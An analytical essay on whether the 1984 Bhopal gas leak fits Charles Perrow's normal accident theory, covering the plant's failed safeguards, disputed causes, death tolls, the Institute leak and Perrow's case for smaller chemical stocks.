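# Charles Perrow on Bhopal: normal accident or organizational negligence

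## Normal accident theory and the Bhopal gas leak

Normal accident theory is an account of why some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019) set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In December of that year, a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal released a cloud of poison gas that killed thousands of people, the deadliest industrial accident on record. Perrow did not think Bhopal confirmed his book, although it seemed to, since chemical plants were among the systems he had described as prone to normal accidents.

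### The theory

Normal accident theory starts from the premise that every part of anything people design, build and run can fail: the design itself, the equipment, the procedures, the operators, the supplies and the surroundings. Designers add spares, buffers and alarms, which work against the failures that somebody foresaw. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry restating the theory, Perrow explained that two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, can combine in a way that nobody had thought of. The combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators, and the damage spreads if the system gives them no time to respond. Perrow called such an accident "normal" because the possibility of it is part of the system, even though it may be very rare.

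Two properties make a system vulnerable. The first, interactive complexity, means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. An assembly line has little of it, because a fault halfway along will not interact in a surprising way with a fault near the end. Perrow called such systems linear. In a chemical plant, by contrast, engineers use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which links parts that would otherwise be unconnected. Other signs of complexity are equipment packed close together, feedback loops, and instruments that show the state of the process only indirectly.

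A system is tightly coupled when there is little slack or delay between its parts, so a failure in one spreads before anyone can stop it. The steps have to follow a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and the only reserves are those the designers thought to include. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, improvise or make substitutions.

A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear: when part of it gives way, everyone understands what is happening, and they may still be unable to prevent the rest from following. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect one another in all sorts of unplanned ways, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, a dean can take back a bad decision, and students can reach the same degree by different courses. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.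 Perrow put the two properties on a two-by-two chart, placing systems by judgment rather than measurement. Some of the entries:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies |

Systems in the top right-hand corner of Perrow's chart are the dangerous ones, but they can move out of it. Air traffic control partly did so once separation rules and narrow routes put some slack between aircraft. Perrow separately considered a system's catastrophic potential, meaning its capacity to kill hundreds or more people, or ruin a large area, in a single event. He wanted society to abandon, drastically shrink or redesign systems in that corner that had great catastrophic potential.

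In addition to his chart of systems, Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. A system accident, or normal accident, is caused by the unanticipated interaction of several failures in a complex, tightly coupled system. In the pure case, no designer, manager or operator has done anything seriously wrong. In a component failure accident, one or more parts, people or procedures fail in ways that could be foreseen and prevented. Component failure accidents are far more common.

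Perrow's model for the system accident was Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where more than half of a reactor core melted in 1979. Four things failed, three of which had failed before; the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have coped with any one of these failures. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of water, which made matters worse. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could make the readings misleading. About two hours in, somebody who had just arrived saw what was wrong. Perrow thought that otherwise the whole core could have melted and breached the containment.

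Even this example does not fully fit the definition. Perrow conceded in *Accidents, Normal* that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. His worrying claim was that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had.

Perrow's chart classifies systems rather than individual accidents, so the position of chemical plants on it doesn't determine which kind of accident Bhopal was. A plant in the dangerous corner is prone to system accidents, but it can also have ordinary ones, from causes such as rusted pipes or budget cuts. Classifying Bhopal requires examining the accident itself, and Perrow, who had put chemical plants in that corner, judged this accident avoidable.

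### The night of 2–3 December 1984

Union Carbide India Limited ran the Bhopal plant, and the American chemical company Union Carbide Corporation owned 50.9 per cent of the Indian company. The plant made insecticide from methyl isocyanate, or MIC, a toxic liquid that boils at 39 °C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. Its vapour is heavier than air and stays near the ground. Plants should store the liquid at or below 0 °C, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), an American review of MIC at another site.

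By late 1984 the Bhopal plant was losing money, and the company planned to close it permanently on 31 December. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), an issue of the process-safety journal *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, reconstructs the weeks before the leak. On 22 October operators ran the final batch of methyl isocyanate (MIC) into tank 610, which then held a little over 40 tonnes, and shut down the unit that made MIC. They still had to turn the stored MIC into pesticide. On 30 November and 1 December they tried to force MIC out of the tank with nitrogen gas, but the tank would not hold pressure.

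During the evening of 2 December, water, probably about a tonne, got into tank 610. It reacted with the MIC and warmed it. The MIC then began to react with itself, which released more heat, and iron, most likely from rusty pipes, sped up the reaction. *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) gives the most detailed timeline; Rohatgi was directing a government laboratory in the city at the time. At about 10:30 pm, workers started to wash out some pipes connected to the tank. When the night shift arrived at 11 pm, the tank's pressure gauge read 10 pounds per square inch, against a recommended 2 or 3. Staff considered this the upper end of normal, and the supervisor and control-room operator assumed the instruments were faulty. By 11:30, people elsewhere in the plant had stinging eyes. Small leaks had happened there before. A worker reported a drip at 11:45, and the supervisor decided to deal with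 it after the tea break.

At 12:40 am the pressure in the tank was approaching 40 pounds per square inch, and the temperature had passed 25 °C, the highest its gauge could show. Within minutes the tank was rumbling and the concrete around it had cracked. The relief valve opened, as designed, to keep the tank from bursting, and the gas rushed through the relief pipes and out of a vent about 30 metres above the ground. It kept escaping for up to two hours.

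The city got no useful warning. The operator set off the toxic-gas siren at 12:50 am, but staff switched it off after five minutes, following company procedure. It did not sound at full blast again until 2:30. The police telephoned the plant but learned nothing useful. The plant manager heard about the leak at 1:45, from the city magistrate. Many residents ran out of their houses into the cloud. Several investigators have pointed out that a wet cloth over the face would have saved a great many of them if anyone had told them to use one.

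The amount of gas released is uncertain, but the 28 to 30 tonnes given in Loss Prevention Bulletin seems more accurate than the National Research Council's figure of more than 40 tons. The higher figure is roughly everything in the tank, which still held an estimated 12.5 tonnes of residue afterwards.

### The death toll

Sources disagree on the death toll, partly because they count different things. Early estimates for the first hours and days were low. Ayres and Rohatgi gave at least 1,750 deaths and probably as many as 2,500. Broughton's medical review, *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005), says at least 3,800 people were killed immediately. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) says as many as 10,000 died within three days. Perrow gave a range of 4,000 to 10,000.

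Estimates that include later deaths vary even more. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. Versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) records that the official count of compensation cases for death rose from the 3,000 the court assumed when it approved a settlement in 1989 to 5,479 in October 2022. This count is best read as a minimum, because victims' families had to prove their claims. An affidavit that the Indian government filed in 2006 put the dead at 15,248. Outlook India's *40 Years Since Bhopal Gas Tragedy* reports that survivors' organizations counted 19,417 deaths up to 2009. Amnesty International now estimates more than 22,000 deaths among the more than 570,000 people exposed. Overall, roughly 2,000 to 10,000 people died in the first days, and between about 5,500 and 22,000 or more died in all.

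### The safeguards

The plant had several layers of protection against exactly this kind of release. Their state that night was as follows.

- The refrigeration unit, which should have kept the MIC near 0 °C and so slowed any reaction, was off and had no coolant in it.
- The high-temperature alarm on the tank gave no warning, and there was no high-pressure alarm at all.
- The scrubber, a tower that neutralizes escaping gas with caustic soda, was idle; the operator tried to start it and could not tell whether it was working.
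- The flare tower, which burns off gas, was out of service because workers had removed a corroded length of pipe and not replaced it.
- The water curtain, a set of jets for knocking gas out of the air, did not reach the top of the vent.
- The spare tank, number 619, was there to take MIC from a tank in trouble, and nobody opened the valve to it. Its gauge showed it about 20 per cent full. It actually held less than a tonne.
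- The public siren sounded for five minutes and then not again until the gas had been escaping for well over an hour.

Although they disagreed about nearly everything else, Union Carbide's investigators and the Indian government's both found that the tank alarms were not working, the refrigeration system was empty, the flare was inoperable, the scrubber was idle and the water curtain was ineffective.

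Accounts differ on some details. Loss Prevention Bulletin dates the end of refrigeration to June 1984. *Learning from Bhopal* (2012), by the engineers Bloch and Jung, dates it to January 1982, after a pump seal shattered and the leak sent about 25 workers to hospital. According to Bloch and Jung, the alarm was silent because staff had disconnected it, since without cooling the tank was always warmer than the 11 °C that triggered it. According to the bulletin, the alarm rang permanently, which would have made it equally useless. The caustic soda in the scrubber was warm the next morning, which suggests that it may have neutralized some of the gas after all.

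### How the water got in

The Indian government's investigation, led by the chemist Srinivas Varadarajan of the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, blamed the pipe-washing. Workers had failed to insert a slip blind, a metal plate that seals off the section being washed, so water could have backed up through shared pipework to the tank. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, lists the objections: the water had to climb 7 metres and travel about 150 metres, the pressure was probably too low, closed valves were in the way, and investigators who drilled into the pipe at its lowest point two months later found it dry. In Macleod's view, none of these quite rules out the explanation, because the runaway reaction could have blown the pipe clear and nobody knows which valves were actually shut.

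Union Carbide attributed the leak to sabotage. It first raised the idea in a legal filing in the spring of 1985, and by that November its chairman, Warren Anderson, was telling employees that a deliberate act was "the only plausible explanation". The vice president for health, safety and environment, Jackson Browning, said much the same at a symposium in London. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* (December 1985), which notes that the company never suggested who might have had a motive. In 1988 Ashok Kalelkar, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which Union Carbide had hired, went further and claimed "virtual certainty" that someone had connected a hose directly to the tank. His evidence was a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and log sheets that seemed to have been altered. Everyone who was on shift that night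 rejects the sabotage theory, but some engineers still find it persuasive. In the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Bhopal*, a former Union Carbide employee calls the pipe-washing story physically impossible and sabotage the likely cause.

Varadarajan answered that a saboteur would have needed to know more than the plant's own engineers, since the safety manuals retrieved from the site did not mention the danger of water. That argument is doubtful, because Loss Prevention Bulletin quotes a 1978 Union Carbide manual that warns of the reaction with water. Kenneth Bloch offered a better reply to Kalelkar in a 2016 book. He proposed that the operators, who had spent days failing to pressurize tank 610, were trying to flush out a leaking valve just above it. In his account, they removed a gauge, attached a hose, and relied on a single closed valve to keep the water out of the tank, but that valve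 was leaking too. This explains Kalelkar's hose and missing gauge without a saboteur, which makes it the simplest account so far, though it is a reconstruction made three decades later.

Nobody will probably ever settle how the water entered the tank. The state government dissolved its own judicial inquiry before it could report, and both remaining investigations were backed by a party to the lawsuits. The company's research director in Bhopal said in 1985 that "both sides have to say what they are saying". Bloch and Jung conclude that the water's exact route does not matter, since the refrigeration and alarms were meant to deal with contamination of the tank however it happened. Macleod argues similarly that even if the cause was sabotage, the company that ran the plant was responsible for keeping the consequences within the site.

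## What Perrow concluded about Bhopal

Perrow, like Bloch and Jung, thought that how the water got into the tank hardly mattered. He believed that somebody in every chemical plant eventually connects the wrong hose or trusts a leaking valve, and that no company could prevent this. He blamed Union Carbide for running a plant in which one such mistake could kill thousands of people.

### An avoidable accident

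A reviewer of a new edition of *Normal Accidents* wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the oil tanker Exxon Valdez had borne out Perrow's warnings "perfectly" (MIT Technology Review, "Normal Accidents", 2000).

Perrow disagreed. On page 35 of *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote of the same four disasters that "none of these were truly system accidents". He argued that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case, and that all four accidents were clearly avoidable. He still thought so eleven years later, when he wrote about the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012). He pointed out that the company that ran Fukushima had just admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evading regulations and training its workers poorly. He called Fukushima an accident waiting to happen because of management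 failures, and named Bhopal as another. He wrote that complexity and coupling had aided the Fukushima disaster but had not caused it.

"Aided" is a fair word for it. Tight coupling made the neglect at Bhopal more damaging, but better management would have prevented the accident.

Even so, in the afterword to the 1999 edition, Perrow called Bhopal "for me the most theoretically significant catastrophe" of the period (quoted in Gupta, 2004, *Bhopal and the Global Movement on Process Safety*). He was interested in its scale. After most accidents people say they were lucky it wasn't worse, but Bhopal, he wrote, "could hardly have been worse; they are hard to arrange". He called the difficulty of producing a disaster this bad the Union Carbide factor.

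### The Union Carbide factor

Perrow started from the fact that hundreds of chemical plants with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal had been running for decades, but there had been only one Bhopal. He did not conclude that the other plants were well run. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007, p. 175), he wrote that American chemical accidents averaged five a day and killed about 250 people a year, usually two or three at a time. Nearly all of these accidents fell far short of a catastrophe because at least one necessary condition was missing.

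*Accidents, Normal* lists the conditions for a catastrophe like Bhopal. There must be a large volume of toxic or explosive material, and the wind must blow the right way or, for an explosion, there must be a spark. People must live nearby in homes that gas can enter, with no warning and no idea that the gas is toxic. The plant's own emergency efforts must also be inadequate. If any one of these conditions is absent, the accident need not become a catastrophe. Perrow saw a likeness to system accidents, which are also rare because everything must come together in just the right way. Bhopal could therefore extend his theory even though it was not a system accident.

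All the conditions held at Bhopal. A shantytown stood next to the plant. According to ARIA (2014), a file from the French government's database of industrial accidents, there was a layer of warmer air above the city that night, and the heavy gas drifted beneath it at ground level. Gupta adds that the company kept telling doctors the gas was only a minor eye irritant.

In each of Perrow's other cases, circumstances limited the harm. A cloud of explosive vapour once drifted over a Florida suburb, but it was night and no cars were around to ignite it. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in and most of the townspeople were away shopping. It still killed 28 people, according to Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009). When the Teton dam in the United States failed, people downstream had a few hours'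 warning and only a few died.

Elsewhere in *The Next Catastrophe* (pages 183 to 186), Perrow describes an accident that illustrates the point even better, though he didn't use it for this purpose. In August 2002 a hose burst at a small chlorine plant in Festus, Missouri. The supplier had mislabelled the hose, which was made of the wrong metal. Corrosion and poor maintenance kept four of the five emergency valves from closing fully. The plant had no way of alerting its neighbours, so firefighters went from door to door with bullhorns. About 48,000 pounds (22 tonnes) of chlorine escaped over three hours, not far below the likely release at Bhopal. Chlorine is much less toxic than MIC, but it can kill. A light wind carried most of it away from the houses, and three people spent a night in hospital.

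Perrow wrote in 2001 that the US government had found 17 American releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. Gupta attributes the figure to a report by the Environmental Protection Agency and gives the period as the 25 years before 1989. Gupta's version is more specific and probably right, since Perrow was careless with dates in his 2001 entry. The difference hardly affects the argument, because the rate is one release every 14 months over Perrow's period and one every 18 months over Gupta's. Both say that the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing. EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety* reports that Paul Orum, a campaigner for the public's right to know about chemical hazards, also said this, and that he said few people lived around the sites.

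The argument's weak point is the idea that the conditions coincide by chance. The wind does change by chance, but a company decides how much it stores and what it tells its neighbours, and at Bhopal those conditions had been in place for years. Gupta reports that a district magistrate ordered the MIC storage moved farther from the population, and that the company delayed until the magistrate's term ended. Some people living by the fence had moved there hoping for a job at the plant.

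Suppose a large release becomes a catastrophe only when five conditions coincide. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, one large release in 32 is a catastrophe. If four of them always hold and only the wind varies, the figure rises to one in two. The Union Carbide factor may therefore hold for chemical plants on average but be a poor guide to the odds at a particular plant. Perrow did not find the factor reassuring. He suspected that the difficulty of killing thousands of people at once was one reason those in power kept building dangerous systems.

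### The error, the plant and the stock

Perrow's fullest account of Bhopal, on pages 177 to 181 of *The Next Catastrophe*, separates the mistake that set off the accident from the condition of the plant. He considers the mistake unavoidable. Whether an operator or a manager made it, he writes, "we should expect such errors". But he thinks the company could have avoided the "wretched condition of the plant", which let the error spread. He describes the broken safeguards and adds that Union Carbide's own inspectors had earlier pointed out the poor instruments. The rest of the chapter adds a third factor, the quantity of poison stored at the plant.

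The amount of MIC stored determined the scale of the disaster, and would have done so even in a better-maintained plant. Perrow says the scrubber could handle five to eight tons of MIC, while the tank could hold seventy. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the Altar of Profit and Power* goes further and argues that none of the emergency systems had enough capacity, even when switched on and working. If so, repairs alone would not have been enough, and the plant needed bigger safeguards or less MIC. Gupta thinks it could have kept hardly any by using MIC as it was made in a continuous process, so that a leak would have released a few kilograms and harmed nobody outside the plant.

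Perrow wrongly writes twice that there was an explosion, and says that the tank "exploded from overheating". The tank did not explode because its relief valve opened in time, and according to ARIA the gas then passed through the scrubber and on to the flare. The mistake is common; the engineer and lawyer Robert Lambrechts also writes that the tank burst. It matters because an explosion would have released the gas directly into the air, and the condition of the scrubber and flare would have made no difference. Since the gas went through both, Perrow's case against the company is stronger than he made it.

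### Institute, West Virginia

Union Carbide had a similar plant at Institute, West Virginia. Soon after Bhopal, the company inspected it, found the conditions exemplary and said that such an accident would be impossible there. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then investigated and also found the plant safe. Union Carbide spent about $5 million on a few improvements that its own inspection had identified, mainly a taller vent tower and a system to detect leaks and predict where the wind would carry them.

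On 11 August 1985 operators at Institute moved a chemical called aldicarb oxime, less dangerous than MIC, into a standby tank. Perrow tells the story on page 179. The operators did not know that the tank had a heating blanket, set to come on as soon as any product arrived. The high-temperature alarm was out of service, the level gauge was broken, and the tank blew. The new tower was not tall enough. The new detection system had no program for aldicarb oxime. Workers fled to the control room, which had gas masks only for its normal crew, and survived by lying on the floor and passing the masks around. About 135 people from the surrounding area went to hospital. Lambrechts puts the release at 4,000 pounds, roughly a fifteenth of the amount at Bhopal. (Perrow's 2001 entry dates this accident eighteen months after Bhopal. His 2007 book has the right interval, eight months.)

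OSHA came back, found hundreds of wilful violations and called the plant an accident waiting to happen. It imposed a $1.4 million fine, which it later reduced. Perrow concluded that "inspections tell us little". Inspectors find that all is well when they visit a plant with a good record, and find plenty of causes when they visit after an accident. He explains in *Accidents, Normal* that the second kind of visit is flawed because investigators blame conditions A and B, which they find at the site, but nobody looks at the plants that had A and B and no accident.

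This objection could apply to Perrow, because he too was writing after the leak when he called Bhopal an accident waiting to happen. He has a good answer, because much of the evidence against the plant dates from before the leak. Gupta records that a Union Carbide safety team made recommendations in 1982 that the plant never fully carried out, and that there had been earlier MIC releases and accidents, one of them fatal.

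Perrow's general claim about inspections is too strong, and evidence later in the same chapter counts against it. In the second half of 2004, the US Coast Guard inspected 2,900 facilities in ports, some of them without notice. It took 312 enforcement actions and restricted or suspended operations at 29 sites. He presents this as a model for the whole chemical industry. So the problem at Institute was probably who was inspecting and what they expected to find, rather than inspection itself.

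Perrow also concluded from the accident at Institute that nobody should explain Bhopal as a third-world plant failing to meet first-world standards. An American plant of the same company, under American regulators, had failed in much the same way. This argument is only partly convincing. According to CrimeTalk, Institute had larger MIC tanks, but it also had a 42,000-gallon emergency dump system and a more powerful back-up, neither of which Bhopal had. The 1985 accident involved a different chemical in a different tank, so it didn't test those defences. It shows that neglect was not peculiar to India, but not that the company had built the two plants to the same standard. If it hadn't, that is a further reason to blame the company rather than the country.

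### Why preventable accidents keep happening

*Accidents, Normal* gives three explanations, on pages 35 and 36, of why so many companies fail to look after plants that could kill thousands, even though they seem to have every reason to do so.

One factor is production pressure. Perrow's example is the petrochemical industry, which gives its riskiest maintenance work to outside contractors with inexperienced, badly paid crews and leaves their deaths out of its safety statistics. Bhopal fits this only loosely, because the pressure there was to lose less money, not to produce more. By Gupta's figures, the plant's output fell from 2,308 tonnes in 1982 to under 1,000 in 1984. The company cut the staff by more than half, and according to Gupta it shut down the refrigeration to save about $20 a day in electricity.

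Perrow also criticized investigations by people with a stake in the result. These tend to fault the operators, because the company then needs only to replace them or improve training, and can leave the plant as it is. He attributes the theory of operator error at Bhopal to Union Carbide's own consultants, Arthur D. Little. This is slightly wrong, since their theory was sabotage, which suited the company even better. Perrow found a parallel in Toulouse, where an explosion at a fertilizer plant killed thirty people in September 2001. The French judge leading the inquiry accused the company of encouraging investigators to suspect terrorists, to distract from its own negligence.

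The remaining explanation is that companies can shift risk onto the public, which Perrow calls the socialization of risk. He describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving its premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It hired more traders, cut back its inspectors and took on riskier properties to bring in more premiums. More of these properties burned or blew up, but the company still profited, and the public bore the losses from the fires. At Bhopal, Union Carbide first offered $200 million in compensation over 30 years. According to Gupta, the company was insured for that amount.

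### Smaller stocks

Perrow argued that if errors are certain, and neither managers nor inspectors can be relied on to keep plants in good order, society should make sure that a badly run plant cannot kill thousands of people. He wanted companies to store less hazardous material and to replace it with safer substances where they could. The Union Carbide factor also supports this remedy, because every chemical catastrophe requires a large volume of material and, unlike the wind, that volume is under the owner's control.

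The main objection came from Nicholas Ashford, whose 1993 study supplied much of Perrow's evidence. Ashford had found that releases from storage were by far the largest kind, six times the size of the next category at primary processors. But he doubted that smaller stocks would help much, because companies that keep less on site may need more deliveries, which add to the risk of train and lorry crashes. Perrow replies on pages 205 and 206 of *The Next Catastrophe* by imagining sixty tons of a chemical stored in six places instead of one. He says an accident at any one of the six would be much less likely than at the single large store, and would do at most a sixth of the damage.

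The claim about likelihood needs more support than Perrow gives it. Suppose that every store, whatever its size, has the same chance *p* of losing its contents in a year. A single store of sixty tons then loses 60*p* tons a year on average. Six stores of ten tons lose 6 × 10*p*, which is also 60*p*, so splitting the stock does not reduce the average loss. But it almost rules out losing all sixty tons at once, because the chance of that falls from *p* to *p*⁶ if the stores fail independently. If only a large release can kill thousands, this is the gain that matters. Perrow also cites research by Paul Kleindorfer, who found that larger plants have more unwanted releases even after allowing for the size of their stocks. That would make *p* lower at the small sites, as Perrow assumed.

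Perrow's best example is DuPont, which used to buy MIC from Union Carbide and keep 40,000 to 50,000 pounds of it in storage. DuPont then found a way to make the chemical itself and use it immediately in a closed loop, with at most two pounds on the premises (pages 208 and 209). Even if the plant were badly run, that amount could not cause another Bhopal. The change also eliminated deliveries, so Ashford's objection doesn't apply.

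Some of Perrow's other examples are less persuasive. Monsanto halved its stocks of highly toxic gases by switching to just-in-time deliveries, which is what worried Ashford. Hoffmann-La Roche hired a contractor to make materials from phosgene, a poison gas, so it no longer had to handle the gas in a large plant of its own. This reduced the damage an accident could do to neighbouring equipment, but it moved the phosgene to somebody else's plant. Some systems cannot shrink at all. Perrow put existing nuclear power plants in this group and thought society should abandon them.

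Accounts differ on how far the chemical industry followed this advice. Gupta writes that companies drastically reduced their stocks after Bhopal, but Perrow saw no significant industry-wide effort. He cites a survey by a chemical workers' union in which 76 per cent of companies' safety measures involved guards and security, and only 17 per cent involved safer processes or smaller stocks. The survey is weak evidence about the response to Bhopal, because it covered the years after the September 2001 terrorist attacks, when companies had an obvious reason to hire guards. The plant at Institute is stronger evidence. Perrow reports that Union Carbide removed the MIC storage there after the disaster, but that by 2001 the plant was again storing 200,000 pounds of the chemical, more than twice what tank 610 had held. A release would have threatened 60,000 people.

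## Whether Bhopal fits the theory

Whether Bhopal was a system accident depends on the definition, and Perrow's changed. In 1984 he looked at how the failures had combined. By 2012 he also considered how hard people had tried to prevent them. He treated these two criteria as one, but an accident can meet either without meeting the other.

### Two tests

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow defined a system accident as the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". A reviewer for the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) quotes this from page 70, along with Perrow's remark on page 9 that people cannot understand such interactions "for some critical period of time". Perrow justified the name by two characteristics of the system, complexity and coupling, in a passage on page 5 quoted in RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*. None of these passages mentions a company's safety efforts.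 By Perrow's definition, even a badly run company can have a system accident if its failures combine in a way nobody expected.

Perrow later made his definition of a normal accident stricter. He wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that in the "quintessential" system accident "no one did anything seriously wrong", which could just describe an ideal case. In 2012 he defined a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and failures still interact unexpectedly. An accident now has to meet a condition about effort as well as one about how failures interact.

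Three Mile Island seems to fail the effort test, since Perrow admitted that people at the company had not tried very hard. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins questioned whether the accident fit the theory, even though it was the theory's model case. If Perrow had applied the test consistently, he might not have classed any accident as a system accident, because investigators of a large accident can nearly always find somebody who ignored a warning or put off a repair.

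The effort test also makes the theory hard to refute. If a critic shows that better management would have prevented some famous accident, Perrow can answer that it was therefore not a normal accident and doesn't count against him. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs for decades without a normal accident, he can answer that such accidents are rare, or that the system has more slack than it seemed to. Each answer may be true, but together they leave very little that could prove him wrong. Perrow saw part of this problem. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a footnote in which he conceded a "possible circularity", because he might have judged how complex and coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents.

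Perrow raises a better question in his discussion of Three Mile Island, which is whether an accident would eventually have happened even if everyone had tried hard. Engineers can look for an answer in a plant's design, without having to find a company with a spotless record. A well-run plant at Bhopal would probably have avoided this accident, but it might still have had a system accident some day.

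### A known danger and an unforeseen route

Bhopal plainly fails the effort test. The interaction test is much closer.

The case against calling Bhopal a system accident is that Union Carbide knew what water would do to MIC. Loss Prevention Bulletin's 1985 summary of the company's own investigation says the refrigeration system used a water-free coolant so that a leak could not let water into the tank. Ron Van Mynen, Union Carbide's director of health and safety, listed the other defences at a press conference in March 1985, including daily sampling of the tank, as well as pipework for reprocessing or destroying contaminated MIC, according to Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*, an analysis by Kenneth Bloch.

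Bloch also found more direct evidence. On 11 September 1984, less than twelve weeks before the leak, Union Carbide's management received a safety survey of the MIC unit at Institute. According to Bhopal Medical Appeal, the inspectors described how cooling water could leak from a condenser and start a runaway reaction in the MIC storage tank. Union Carbide had used the blueprints of that unit to build the one at Bhopal. The survey concerned a different plant and a different source of water, but the inspectors had anticipated the essential event. The company's inspectors had also criticized Bhopal itself in 1982. According to *Corporate Killing* (Jones, 1988), they noted, among other things, that managers often gave workers jobs they were not qualified to do.

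Perrow's theory does, however, concern connections like the jumper line, which link parts that the designers had kept separate. The MIC tanks had two sets of vent pipes, one for routine venting and one for gas escaping through the relief valves, and a later modification joined them with the jumper line. Gupta lists this pipe among the causes of the accident because it gave water a way into the tank. If the pipe-washing theory is right, water from the washing crossed through it from one set of pipes to the other and ran down into tank 610.

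The jumper line matters only if the water came that way. Macleod also describes a theory in which a worker who meant to connect nitrogen to the tank connected water by mistake. Others dismissed this because the two lines had different colours and nozzle sizes. Macleod points out that an estimated 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars despite similar precautions. If a worker did make this mistake at Bhopal, the accident began with a simple slip and was not complex. The water's route therefore affects the result of the interaction test, though it hardly affects who was to blame.

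The best case for an unforeseen interaction doesn't need the jumper line. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace the danger to a series of changes, each of which solved a problem:

1. Union Carbide's standards required stainless steel for equipment handling MIC, because rust makes MIC turn into a solid that clogs pipes and stops valves from closing. To save money, the Indian company built the vent pipes from carbon steel, which rusts.
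2. This seemed acceptable because nitrogen flowed constantly through the vents. Its original purpose was to prevent fire, but it also kept out the moist air that causes rust.
3. The pumps for moving MIC to the pesticide unit proved unreliable, so staff began to push the MIC out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build up the pressure, they had to close the vent valve, which cut off the nitrogen protecting the pipes.
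4. The pipes rusted and clogged. Staff started washing them with water, which the original design had not required.
5. The new method of moving MIC worked only if the vent valve closed tightly, and the deposits stopped it from doing so. To get MIC out of tank 610, staff would have had to clean a valve right beside it.

By the end, workers were regularly using water near a chemical that had to stay dry. Bloch and Vaughen quote the Indian government's scientists, who found in 1985 that the plant's staff accepted the clogging and the washing as routine.

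The change to nitrogen may also explain why the operators misread the pressure gauge. The designers meant the tank to stay at about 2 pounds per square inch, but moving MIC with nitrogen required at least 14, and staff had spent two days trying to raise the pressure in this tank. A reading of 10 would have stood out under the original design, but by December 1984 it looked unremarkable. The Loss Prevention Bulletin summary calls the operator "justified" in thinking it normal, and *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India*, from the British safety regulator HSE, also puts it within the tank's working range. The warning sign was that the pressure had risen fivefold in 40 minutes, but the shift had changed in between, and nobody knows whether the new operator had seen the earlier reading.

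Whether Bhopal was a system accident depends on whether "unanticipated" means that nobody foresaw the interaction or that nobody could have. The Columbia reviewer allowed for both, writing of reactions that people had not anticipated "and often could not have been" expected to. Perrow's later definitions require that nobody could have foreseen the interaction. Bhopal meets only the weaker condition, that nobody did. Union Carbide's own standard ruled out carbon steel because of the rust, and an engineer who used that standard to review the switch to nitrogen could have worked out most of what followed. Perrow was right to call the accident avoidable, though it developed in a more complex way than his short accounts suggest.

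### Complexity or corporate killing

Several writers have nevertheless treated Bhopal as an example of the theory. The Columbia reviewer wrote within months of the leak that Perrow's insights helped to explain it. But the reviewer's evidence is mostly ordinary failures: faulty equipment, a supervisor who put off an investigation until after tea, and evacuation buses that everybody forgot. MIT Technology Review said that Bhopal bore out Perrow's warnings, and that investigators now look for unexpected interactions among design flaws, human errors and "broken or deluded organizations", and often find them. That standard is so loose that almost any large accident would meet it.

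Höpfl and Matilal, in *Complexity and catastrophe*, also discuss Bhopal as the failure of a complex system and stress that such failures have long histories. Their paper isn't much help in classifying the accident because its narrative, which they describe as deliberately uncritical, mixes research with journalism and unchallenged assertions to show how people construct stories about disasters. They also report that the safety systems were "grossly under-designed and inoperative", which points towards preventable failure.

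Tara Jones, a campaigner against toxic hazards in Ireland, took the opposite view. After describing how Union Carbide ran the plant, Jones wrote, "Yet none of this was an accident." Jones noted that the company had insisted on large MIC tanks over the objections of its Indian engineers. The tank's pressure, temperature and level indicators had been malfunctioning for more than a year, and workers who refused jobs they had no training for had their pay cut. Jones took much of this from a 1985 report by international trade unions, which had an interest in the matter, but the report matches what other investigators found about the plant's condition.

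In *Corporate Killing: Bhopals Will Happen*, Jones argued that complex plants, combined with managers who take control away from workers, make accidents "normal" to the chemical industry. This is closer to Perrow's view than the book's main title suggests. Perrow would have agreed that more accidents were coming, but he would have disagreed with calling them "normal", a word he kept for accidents that good management could not prevent.

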